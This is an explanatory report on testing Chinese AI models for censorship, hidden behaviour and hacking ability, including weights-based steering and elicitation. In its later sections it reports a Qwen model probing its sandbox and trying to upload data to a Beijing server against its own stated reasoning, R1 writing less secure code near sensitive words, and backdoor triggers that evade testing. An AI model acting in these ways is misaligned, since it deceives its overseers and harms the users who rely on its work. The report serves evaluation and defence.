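Self-hosting lets an evaluator tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from something around the model, such as a filter or hidden instructions. If a downloaded model refuses a question with neither of these added, the refusal comes from the weights. If the same version answers on the evaluator's machine but refuses in the developer's app, something around the model causes the refusal.

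Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes told users to change the subject and then erased the conversation. Model weights can't erase a conversation on their own, so the erasure must have come from the service running the model.

DeepSeek V3 was an early example of the difference. China Media Project (2025) cites the technology writer Kevin Xu, who observed that V3 would discuss Tiananmen and Xi Jinping when run on local computers. Naseh and colleagues later ran V3 on Microsoft's Azure service and found that it censored only about 13% of the prompts that R1 had censored.

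Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship persisted in the version people could download and run privately. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models itself, so its results also apply to the weights.

A direct comparison in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) seems to conflict with this. Arbabi and Kerschbaum put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to R1 on DeepSeek's own service, R1 on Amazon's servers, and six other chatbots and models, then measured how far each one's answers differed from the rest. DeepSeek's own service stood out, but the Amazon-hosted version did not.

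Differences in how hosts start the model may explain the conflict. R1's censored answers almost always skip the reasoning stage. When Naseh and colleagues added text that made R1 begin to reason, it fully answered 97.86% of the prompts it had censored. A host whose software starts the reasoning automatically could therefore get much franker answers from the same weights. Running the same questions on the downloaded weights with and without this automatic start would test the explanation. Standing out is also a relative measure, so the Amazon version could have censored some answers and still looked normal on average.

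*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots gave almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese when tested with over 100 prompts. CAISI, by contrast, found large differences between languages for Kimi K2 Thinking. A filter that recognises banned topics in any language could make an app's answers more consistent across languages than those of the model inside it. But the two tests used different models and questions, so a filter may not explain the difference.

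The experiment by Liu and colleagues can't separate the model's refusals from the hosting platform's blocks either, because they counted blocks such as those by Qwen's content inspection as refusals by the model. The results for their two open-weight models are suggestive, but one is Meta's Llama, and the average doesn't show how much of the gap came from Qwen. Running Kimi K2.6's published weights on the same requests would show how many of its refusals come from the model itself.

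### Who decides what counts as a narrative

CAISI's score depends on its list of talking points, and CAISI is part of the government of China's main rival. A model can also agree with the party and be right, for example when it credits China with a large fall in poverty. In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI avoided this problem by reporting only "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, but it then had to judge what was misleading.

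Liu and colleagues didn't have to decide what was true about China, because they compared how a model treated the same request in different places. Arbabi and Kerschbaum compared a model with other models instead of with a correct answer, so their method would miss a bias that all the models share.

CAISI asks American models the same questions about China, which is a fair comparison for that one kind of bias, but it doesn't test whether they repeat misleading American positions. Frank came closer to an equal test by pairing sensitive Chinese subjects with Western ones, such as Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings and Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. Of the 46 models he tested, a few Chinese ones treated the Chinese and Western subjects differently, and none of the leading Western models did. Liu and colleagues also used American cities in their foreign setting,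 and the American models refused none of those requests.

American models did worse on other tests. They refused 23% of the requests that Liu and colleagues set in China, and *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. In a NewsGuard test, eleven chatbots, ten of them Western, repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. These rates can't be compared with the 67% for the five Chinese chatbots, because that figure includes evasive answers.

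### State instruction or filtered training data

A model could learn to avoid or distort a subject from censored Chinese websites in its training data, without anyone deliberately training it to do so. Results from foreign models suggest that this happens. Fortune (2026) reports that American models gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, but found no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested.

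Filtered training data explains slanted answers better than it explains refusals. Pan and Xu reason that if filtering were the main cause of censorship, models would censor more in Chinese than in English. They did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups of models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions about China, so weaker technology or a general shortage of data can't explain all of it.

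ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the Interim Measures, refused to answer least often. This is consistent with the rules having increased refusals, though Pan and Xu note that the model's academic origins might also explain it.

DeepSeek's models provide stronger evidence that later training affects censorship. R1 and V3 share a base model, yet V3 answered most of the prompts that R1 censored. The selection of prompts exaggerates this difference but probably doesn't fully explain it. DeepSeek therefore seems to have added much of R1's censorship during later training.

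Such training needs very little data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan.

Training a model on a censored model's answers doesn't make it censor if few of those answers are censored. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's outputs, and these models censored their answers to at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a similar case. One of DeepSeek's open models denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but a model distilled from it acknowledged the evidence.

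None of these comparisons shows who made the decision to censor. DeepSeek might have followed a regulator's instruction, guessed what a regulator would want, or copied answers from a model that was already censored. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish regulation as the cause.

### Wording and grading

The wording of a question can also change the results. Pan and Xu give the example of Ai Weiwei, whom a question might call an "artist" or a "pro-democracy activist". They used the same wording for every model, so the comparison between models is fair, but different wording might have produced different rates. An ordinary question can accidentally trigger a refusal. DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, perhaps because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

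When a model refuses a prompt because of its harmful wording, the refusal can look like political censorship. Naseh and colleagues examined an older public set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts were requests for something dangerous in a Chinese setting, so a refusal was weak evidence of political censorship.

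Small samples make these problems worse. Frank first screened models with eight prompts per condition and seemed to find political bias in many of them. Most of those effects disappeared with 32 prompts.

AI graders are more reliable on simple judgements than on fine-grained ones. In Liu and colleagues' study, they agreed closely with human coders on whether a model had refused. When Frank asked AI graders to sort answers into eight categories, they agreed with a human rater only 54–57% of the time.

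## Censorship and hidden behaviour examined inside the model

A Chinese model that gives a false or empty answer about Tiananmen Square may lack the facts or be withholding them. Researchers who have the weights can often find out which by changing the model's internals and asking again. They can also observe its internal activity when it refuses. These methods are much less reliable at finding behaviour nobody has seen yet, such as a hidden response to a rare phrase.

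### Activations and directions

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations depend on the text, while the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. In a small model, each list has a few thousand numbers, which together give a position in a space with a few thousand dimensions, just as two numbers give a position on a map.

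Prompts that a model treats alike often lie close together in this space. If the prompts it refuses are mostly on one side and those it answers are on the other, the line from one group to the other is a direction for refusal. A researcher can measure how far along that line a new prompt lies and predict whether the model will refuse it.

A direction that predicts refusals well might only track whether a prompt mentions China. Researchers therefore also shift the model's activations along that direction while it runs, which they call steering. If this makes refusals appear and disappear, the direction helps to cause them.

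### How one experiment found a censorship direction

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied small models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. R1 usually skips its reasoning when it gives a stock political answer, and the small models did the same. Cyberey and Evans gave them 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, 513 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model refused or skipped its reasoning.

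| Model size (parameters) | Refused, sensitive | Skipped reasoning, sensitive | Skipped reasoning, harmful | Skipped reasoning, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25.0 | 59.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 billion | 32.4 | 75.3 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 32 billion | 43.6 | 74.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

When the models refused a sensitive prompt, they had almost always skipped their reasoning first. On another 33% to 44% of the sensitive prompts, they skipped the reasoning but still answered, and many of those answers followed the Chinese government's line.

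Naseh and colleagues, by contrast, found that models distilled from R1 censored almost nothing. As with R1 itself, the difference may come from whether the software forces the model to start reasoning, which Cyberey and Evans did not do. The choice of prompts probably matters too. One of the two sets of sensitive prompts contains questions that an older Qwen model had refused, which would tend to raise censorship rates for models built on Qwen.

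To find the direction, Cyberey and Evans needed a number for how strongly each prompt made the model skip its reasoning. These models make the choice in a single token. After the marker that opens the reasoning, one kind of line break leads into ordinary reasoning and another leads straight to the end of it. The score is

score = probability of skipping − probability of reasoning

A score of 1 means that the model is certain to skip, and −1 means that it is certain to reason.

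The researchers then recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, in every layer. They used prompts with scores near zero as a neutral reference point. They averaged the offsets of the "skip" prompts from this point, giving more weight to prompts with stronger scores, and did the same for the "reason" prompts. The difference between the two averages gave one candidate direction for each layer. They tested the candidates on fresh prompts and kept the one that best matched the scores.

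In the 7-billion-parameter model, a prompt's position along this direction closely tracked its score. On average, sensitive prompts lay furthest towards skipping, followed by harmful and then harmless ones.

The last step was to change the activations:

new activation = old activation − its part along the direction + λ × a full-strength step

Setting λ to zero removes the activation's component along the direction. The model then became about equally likely to skip reasoning or to reason, as expected if this direction largely determines the decision. It skipped reasoning more often when λ was positive and less often when λ was negative. The direction therefore affects whether the model reasons, and doesn't only indicate that a prompt is about China.

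In one of Cyberey and Evans's examples, with λ at −1, the model listed reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship, so it had information that it normally withheld. On Taiwan, the unsteered model upheld Beijing's One-China principle. At −0.5 it described the issue as complex, and at −1.5 it called Taiwan an independent nation. This change is harder to interpret because Taiwan's status is a political dispute, and the strongest steering may have given the model a new slant instead of revealing a hidden fact.

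### Recovering facts that a model withholds

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that measured how much information censored Chinese models withhold. Most earlier research on recovering hidden knowledge used models that the researchers had trained to lie, and those lies may be unusually easy to detect. This experiment used censored Chinese models because their developers had already trained them to withhold information.

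The team had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. For each question, they collected claims that GPT-4.1 mini made repeatedly and had a Google model check them. This gave over 1,500 facts, such as that the Goddess of Democracy statue was a symbol of the Tiananmen protests. An error that both American models shared would count as a fact, but that is unlikely for most details of this kind.

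The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. They recovered 26% of the facts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two main models. After they trained it further on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the sensitive topics, they recovered 73%. The new training contained none of the missing facts, so the model must already have had them.

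Two methods that don't change the weights also worked well. One puts the question in a plain document instead of a chat. The other puts 16 questions that the model has already answered truthfully before it. Much of the second method's effect remained when the earlier questions were random, and further training on ordinary chat examples also made answers more truthful. The censorship may therefore depend partly on the model being in a familiar kind of conversation, and may weaken when anything disrupts that.

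Both methods also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all started with honesty scores below 30 out of 100 and improved considerably. Neither method requires changing the weights, but the plain-document method requires control over the exact text the model receives, which a hosted chat service may not allow.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways to detect false answers without knowing the truth in advance. They showed each censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. The censored models judged nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. But when the researchers asked the smaller censored model directly whether anything in the answer it had just given was inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

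Another detector, called a probe, is a simple formula that estimates from the activations whether an answer is false. The team trained it on statements that each appeared twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. It worked about as well as self-grading on the smaller model but less well on the larger one. The test left out answers that were hard to label as true or false, so all these detectors would probably make more mistakes in ordinary use.

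No method removed every falsehood. When a fact stays missing, either the model never learned it or the method failed to bring it out, and the test can't show which.

### Comparing Chinese and Western models

These experiments started with known kinds of censorship. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead compared two models and looked for any differences. Bricken works at Anthropic, and Jiralerspong was a fellow there.

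Their tool, a crosscoder, learns a list of "features" from the activations of two models as they read the same text. Each feature is a direction that becomes active on a particular theme. The researchers designed a version that reserves some features for each model alone and shares the rest between them. They trained it on 100 million matched pairs of activations from web pages and chats. AI tools then described what each feature responded to, and the researchers steered the interesting ones to see their effects.

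Researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found a feature in Qwen that they named "CCP alignment". Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen. When they strengthened the feature, it wrote something close to propaganda, and when they weakened it, the answer became more truthful. Across 30 prompts, steering the feature strongly changed how closely Qwen's answers followed the party's line but had almost no effect on Llama's. Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

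A second comparison, between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and a small DeepSeek model, also found a CCP alignment feature in the Chinese model. This result is not fully independent of the first, because DeepSeek made the model by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base on R1-0528's outputs. The feature could have come from Alibaba's base model, DeepSeek's training or both.

The researchers don't say whether deliberate training or slanted data produced any of these features. Llama may still contain information about the party's views, since the absence of the Qwen feature shows only that Llama doesn't represent them in the same way.

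The broad CCP feature appeared in all five training runs of the crosscoder, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features, such as those for Taiwan and Hong Kong, in two or three. Most features that the crosscoder assigned to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The method is therefore best for identifying features to test in other ways.

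The method can also find features that researchers don't expect. Earlier work had led the researchers to look for political features, but they didn't expect to find a feature in gpt-oss that controls copyright refusals. When they strengthened it, the model refused, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

### Insecure code near political words

Censorship training might also affect work unrelated to politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt contained words that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the effect.

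Without such words, R1 wrote code with security flaws 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is a relative increase of 43%, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred. CrowdStrike described the increase as up to 50%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, often after planning the code in its reasoning.

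CrowdStrike suggested that political training had given DeepSeek's R1 negative associations with certain words, and that these affected its coding. This explanation is plausible, because other research has found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 to sabotage anyone.

A more ordinary possible explanation is that any unusual detail, political or not, makes the model write less secure code. CrowdStrike also tried many phrases, and the largest of many measured effects is usually partly due to chance. Running the same tasks with equally unusual places that are not sensitive in China would help separate these explanations.

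Standard coding tests would miss such an effect because they rarely mention Tibet. Even someone who suspected this phrase would need about 400 programs with it and 400 without it to reliably detect a rise from 19% to 27%.

### Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing

The most widely reported case of unexpected behaviour in a Chinese open-weight model comes from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, describes a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of Alibaba's smaller models. By then users had downloaded the model more than three million times, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

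Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a defensive task from a Microsoft benchmark. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection.

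*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that such attempts occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 and that the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere reran the task. Cohere calculated that a service handling ten million agent steps a week could still make up to 100 such calls a week.

Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own network command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. Between 23% and 36% of the completions used the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and an Alibaba service was the most common of these hosts.

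These percentages don't show how often the model would contact such addresses unprompted, because Cohere had already written part of a network command for it. Cornelißen also objects that Cohere published only one record of the original incident, which stops before the result of the upload, and that the 64 addresses the model generated in the follow-up included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and obvious placeholders. The news site VentureBeat looked for the Beijing storage address and found that it didn't exist, though it may have existed during the test.

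Nobody had tested other models in the same sandbox either, so the incident can't show that Qwen is unusual. If another model did this once in 100,000 calls, a tester would need about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Training seems the more likely cause. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated computer environments and reward them for completing tasks. Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that if many of Alibaba's environments stored files on Alibaba Cloud, the model could have learned to send files there. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said that his company's own models had also developed strange behaviours in training. A short test string would be useless to a spy, though a program meant to steal data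 might send one first to check the connection.

Cohere sells its own models to governments and called in the same post for rules on where models come from, so it benefits if governments distrust Chinese models. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), and by 27 October it had not answered VentureBeat or The Register. Alibaba announced when it launched Qwen4-Max in November that it had removed training data meant to improve attack skills. Stan notes that this followed scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, but Alibaba didn't explain the upload in the announcement.

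Whatever the cause, the incident makes self-hosting look less safe than many companies assume. Model weights can't send data out by themselves, but an agent with a command line and an internet connection can, even when the model runs on the company's own machines. Because the model's reasoning didn't match its actions, a company also can't rely on that reasoning to warn it and has to check and restrict the commands themselves.

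### Why a rare trigger is hard to find

Cohere found the behaviour because it happened during a test. A backdoor is a harmful response that someone has trained a model to give only after a particular trigger, so it might never appear in a test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with deliberate flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed this behaviour, and standard safety training didn't remove it.

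A tester who has the weights can try as many prompts as the hardware allows, but can't try every prompt that might trigger hidden behaviour. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 7.6 × 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens, which would take over two trillion years to test at a million a second. A trigger could also be longer than five tokens or depend on a topic instead of exact words.

Reading the weights directly can't yet rule out hidden behaviour, because nobody can translate billions of numbers into a full list of what a model will do. Comparing models' internals with a crosscoder can also miss a trigger, because the crosscoder learns only from the activations it is trained on. If the trigger never occurs in its 100 million training pairs, the crosscoder may not detect the hidden response.

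The training data might contain clues, but Chinese developers don't publish it. Willison (2025) relays Nathan Lambert's argument that many companies avoid Qwen and DeepSeek models, even on their own machines, because without the data nobody can rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it writes. Nobody can rule this out for American open-weight models released without their data either. Even with the data, the relevant examples might be hard to spot, since 30 censored answers were enough to make a small Qwen model censor new questions about Taiwan.

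Some methods search for unknown triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner that relies on models tending to memorise the examples that create a backdoor. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments cause unusual internal activity and outputs.

| Models tested | Result |
|---|---|
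| 41 with a backdoor that produces a fixed output | Found 36, missed 5 |
| 6 with a backdoor that produces insecure code | Found 5, missed 1 |
| 13 without a backdoor | No false alarms |

These are good results, but the scanner still missed about one backdoor in eight. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 200 times larger than the largest of these, and a developer could design a backdoor to evade known scanners. A clean scan therefore offers some reassurance, especially against crude tampering, but doesn't prove that a model is safe.

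### The House committees' claim

One of the main findings of the November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". During their seven-month investigation, the committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor), reviewed internal evaluation records, and consulted AI developers and academic researchers.

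The claim is plausible, and the research on R1's code supports it better than the examples in the committees' foreword do. Those examples include the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Both concern what an attacker can do with a capable model, and don't show a model acting against the company that runs it. The committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so some of their evidence is not public.

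The committees also warn that products built on a Chinese model inherit its training and behaviour, often without disclosing its origin. This can happen, but further training sometimes weakens the behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues found that training a censored Qwen model on ordinary chat examples was enough to make it more truthful. A company that has adapted a Chinese model therefore needs to test its own version, since results for the original may no longer apply.

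## Chinese models tested without their weights

Outsiders have had to test some leading Chinese models without their weights. Moonshot and Z.ai offered Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 through their own services for up to two weeks before publishing the weights. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, does the same with its main Doubao models. These cases are the closest available comparison to a world where Chinese companies publish no weights.

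### Kimi K3 before its release

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its apps and API and promised the weights by 27 July. A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published results from ExploitBench, in which a model builds attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, and from The Last Ones, the simulated company network.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
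| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 runs | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Shen notes that the American models included in the average were not named.

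K3's score of 0 out of 41 is strong evidence of a real gap, since a model that could fully exploit more than about 7% of such flaws would probably have managed it at least once. The single complete attack on the network is much harder to interpret, because with only ten runs, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. That one run also raised the average, since the other nine must have averaged only about step 15. Reaching step 17 is probably less than half of the work, because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed.

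The institutes based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error. It also rests on the assumption that skill at attacking a browser engine is a fair guide to other hacking skills. The network attack involved some of those other skills, such as breaking into websites and taking apart compiled programs, but the institutes did not test them separately or count them in the estimate.

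The institutes attribute the small number of tests to K3's hosting setup but don't describe it. They may have used Moonshot's own API or one of the outside hosts that were preparing for the release. Lack of time seems a weaker explanation, because CAISI also published its DeepSeek V4 Pro results a week after that model's release, and with the weights it covered nine benchmarks in five domains. The institutes may have cared most about K3's hacking ability, but the difference in breadth is large. They published nothing on K3's mathematics, software engineering, resistance to hijacking or willingness to answer dangerous biology questions, all of which CAISI covered in its 21-page report on GLM-5.2.

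Moonshot released K3's weights on time, and AISI had said that once the weights were out, it would give K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. The institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August, 16 days after the release, but they still call it preliminary, and the overall estimate still depends on one benchmark. Neither seems to have published a fuller assessment since, possibly because Z.ai announced the stronger GLM-5.3 two days after the update.

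Others did use the files. Agarwal tested the official weights on another company's servers by 10 August, and *K2-Horizon* included K3 in its safety comparison. Z.ai also lists an ExploitBench score of 32.2% for K3 in its *GLM-5.3* model card, but it may have copied that score from the institutes rather than replicated the government result, because the notes on that benchmark describe a test of GLM-5.3 only.

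### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on safeguards. In a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a release.

The company's main claims were about hacking. It reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. It also reported that GLM-5.3 scored well below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, at 54.4% against 78.0%. Baptista and Chen noted that nobody outside Z.ai had verified these results.

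Outsiders could quickly check GLM-5.3's general ability. According to SemiAnalysis, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 60 on its Intelligence Index on 18 August, four days after the announcement. That score was level with Kimi K3's and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, seven points above GLM-5.2's. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis also had scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro within about a day of its October launch, 11 days before Moonshot posted the weights. A buyer who wants to know how well a new model writes ordinary code therefore loses little by not having the weights yet.

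The hacking claims took longer to check. Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API during the delay, but Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai would offer its most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. Axios described a tiered programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due, and Anthropic and Japan's AI Safety Institute followed. Users have also posted results on the model's Hugging Face page, including one in which GLM-5.3 solved 12 of 77 tasks on a version of the Terminal-Bench test made up of especially long jobs.

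One of Z.ai's comparisons shows why being able to rerun a developer's test is useful. In ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, Z.ai set time limits of two and six hours and calculated each model's time from the speed of its hosted service. It used 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3.

| Model | Time limit | Most text it could write | Tasks solved, out of 869 |
|---|---|---|---|
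| GLM-5.3 | 2 hours | about 830,000 tokens | 105 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 hours | about 290,000 tokens | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 hours | about 860,000 tokens | 70 |

After two hours, GLM-5.3 had solved almost three times as many tasks as K3. GLM-5.3 solved one and a half times as many when both could write about the same amount of text. Speed matters to an attacker who is short on time, but a model's speed depends heavily on the host's hardware and how many customers share it. Someone with both sets of weights can give both models the same token limit and measure the difference in skill directly.

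The delay is hard to evaluate. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changed the weights. To find out what the two weeks of extra work achieved, a researcher would need to compare the published version with the one from 14 August, which Z.ai has not released. In Anthropic's later tests, simple techniques usually got past the published model's safeguards, which suggests that any improvement was limited.

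### Models that stay closed

Alibaba gave some users a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and launched it five days later. Anyone can pay to use it through Alibaba's API, but nobody outside the company can download it. At launch the public had only Alibaba's own scores. Stan compares these with the company's claim to have beaten leading rivals at coding. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. It scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Outsiders can rerun both tests through the API, but only with the settings Alibaba offers.

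Other claims about Qwen4-Max are much harder to check. Alibaba says the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67, but it measured this on an internal test. It also says it removed training data meant to improve attack skills. If an outsider found that Qwen4-Max is bad at building attacks, the cause could be the missing data, the model's safety training or a filter on Alibaba's servers. Qwen4-Max also has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same number as Qwen3.8-Max, so it may be the older model with further training. Anyone can settle such a question about GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 by comparing their files.

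ByteDance's models have received much less outside attention than their popularity would suggest. The company publishes the weights of some models, but its Doubao family, one of the two most widely used in China, is known abroad mainly through a few studies that included it among several models. The broadest of these, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined the safety of seven models, including Doubao 1.8 and ByteDance's image generator Seedream 4.5. Most of the team work at Fudan University and other Shanghai institutions. Liu, Yu and colleagues also included a Doubao model in their study of requests for political help.

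Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published a capability lag for Doubao. If ByteDance had a model well ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro and offered it to customers, outsiders could probably tell by running public benchmarks through its API. They would know much less about its hacking ability or what it could do without its safeguards.

A developer's claim about a system can go unchecked when outsiders can't easily test it. The Chinese security company 360 announced in June that its flaw-finding system Tulongfeng had matched Anthropic's Mythos. Baptista and Chen noted in August that nobody had independently verified this. Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws, and within seven weeks CAISI and Anthropic had both published tests of the model's hacking ability. GLM-5.2, which was open from its first day, attracted even more testers. The two government institutes tested it, as did the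 non-profit SaferAI, which found that it refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What the host sees and controls

Every question sent through an API reaches the host's machines in readable form, because the model needs the text to produce an answer. Encryption protects the question only in transit. The host doesn't receive the answer key, but hundreds of exam-like questions from one account are easy to spot, and a developer could have experts work out the answers. The questions can also leak by accident if the company trains on its customers' conversations. Agent tests reveal even more, because the host sees the files, the error messages and, when the model succeeds, a working solution.

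Even a small leak can distort a result. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the tasks in a private test, and its developer trains it on a random fifth of those tasks. If the model then solves all of that fifth and still 40% of the rest, its score rises to 52%. If the tasks are equally difficult, that is a gain of about 84 points on CAISI's scale, which would make the model look about six weeks more advanced at the pace of American progress up to April 2026. The leak would also make the test less useful for every later model from the same company.

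A host can promise not to keep or train on what customers send, but an outside tester can rarely verify that it keeps the promise. With open weights, the tester can run the model privately or choose a host that has no model of its own to improve. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro without using the developers' own services, which kept its private tasks away from Z.ai and DeepSeek. Qwen4-Max is available only through Alibaba's API and apps, so testers must either send Alibaba any private questions or leave them out.

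The host can also change the model between tests. K3 launched with only its longest reasoning setting, and Moonshot planned to add shorter ones later, so customers who repeated a test after a few weeks might have been using a different service. Laboratories that download a model's weights can compare digital fingerprints of the files to confirm that they have exactly the same model. If the weights aren't available, testers can only repeat the same questions and look for differences, and they would need about 1,100 questions on each date to reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%. Even then, they couldn't tell whether the host had changed the weights, a filter or the hidden instructions.

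Users of an API may not know whose model they are testing. In August a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, a site that gives access to models from many companies. Z.ai later confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, and published its weights.

Filters cause the most trouble in tests of dangerous skills. If someone had tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability through Z.ai's API in August, the screening system might have blocked many of the requests. The resulting low score would have been a poor guide to what people could do with the weights two weeks later. Filtering probably did not affect the K3 assessment much, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

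Finally, a host can refuse access or withdraw it. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable. A foreign laboratory studying Fable at the time of the shutdown would have had to stop, but nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

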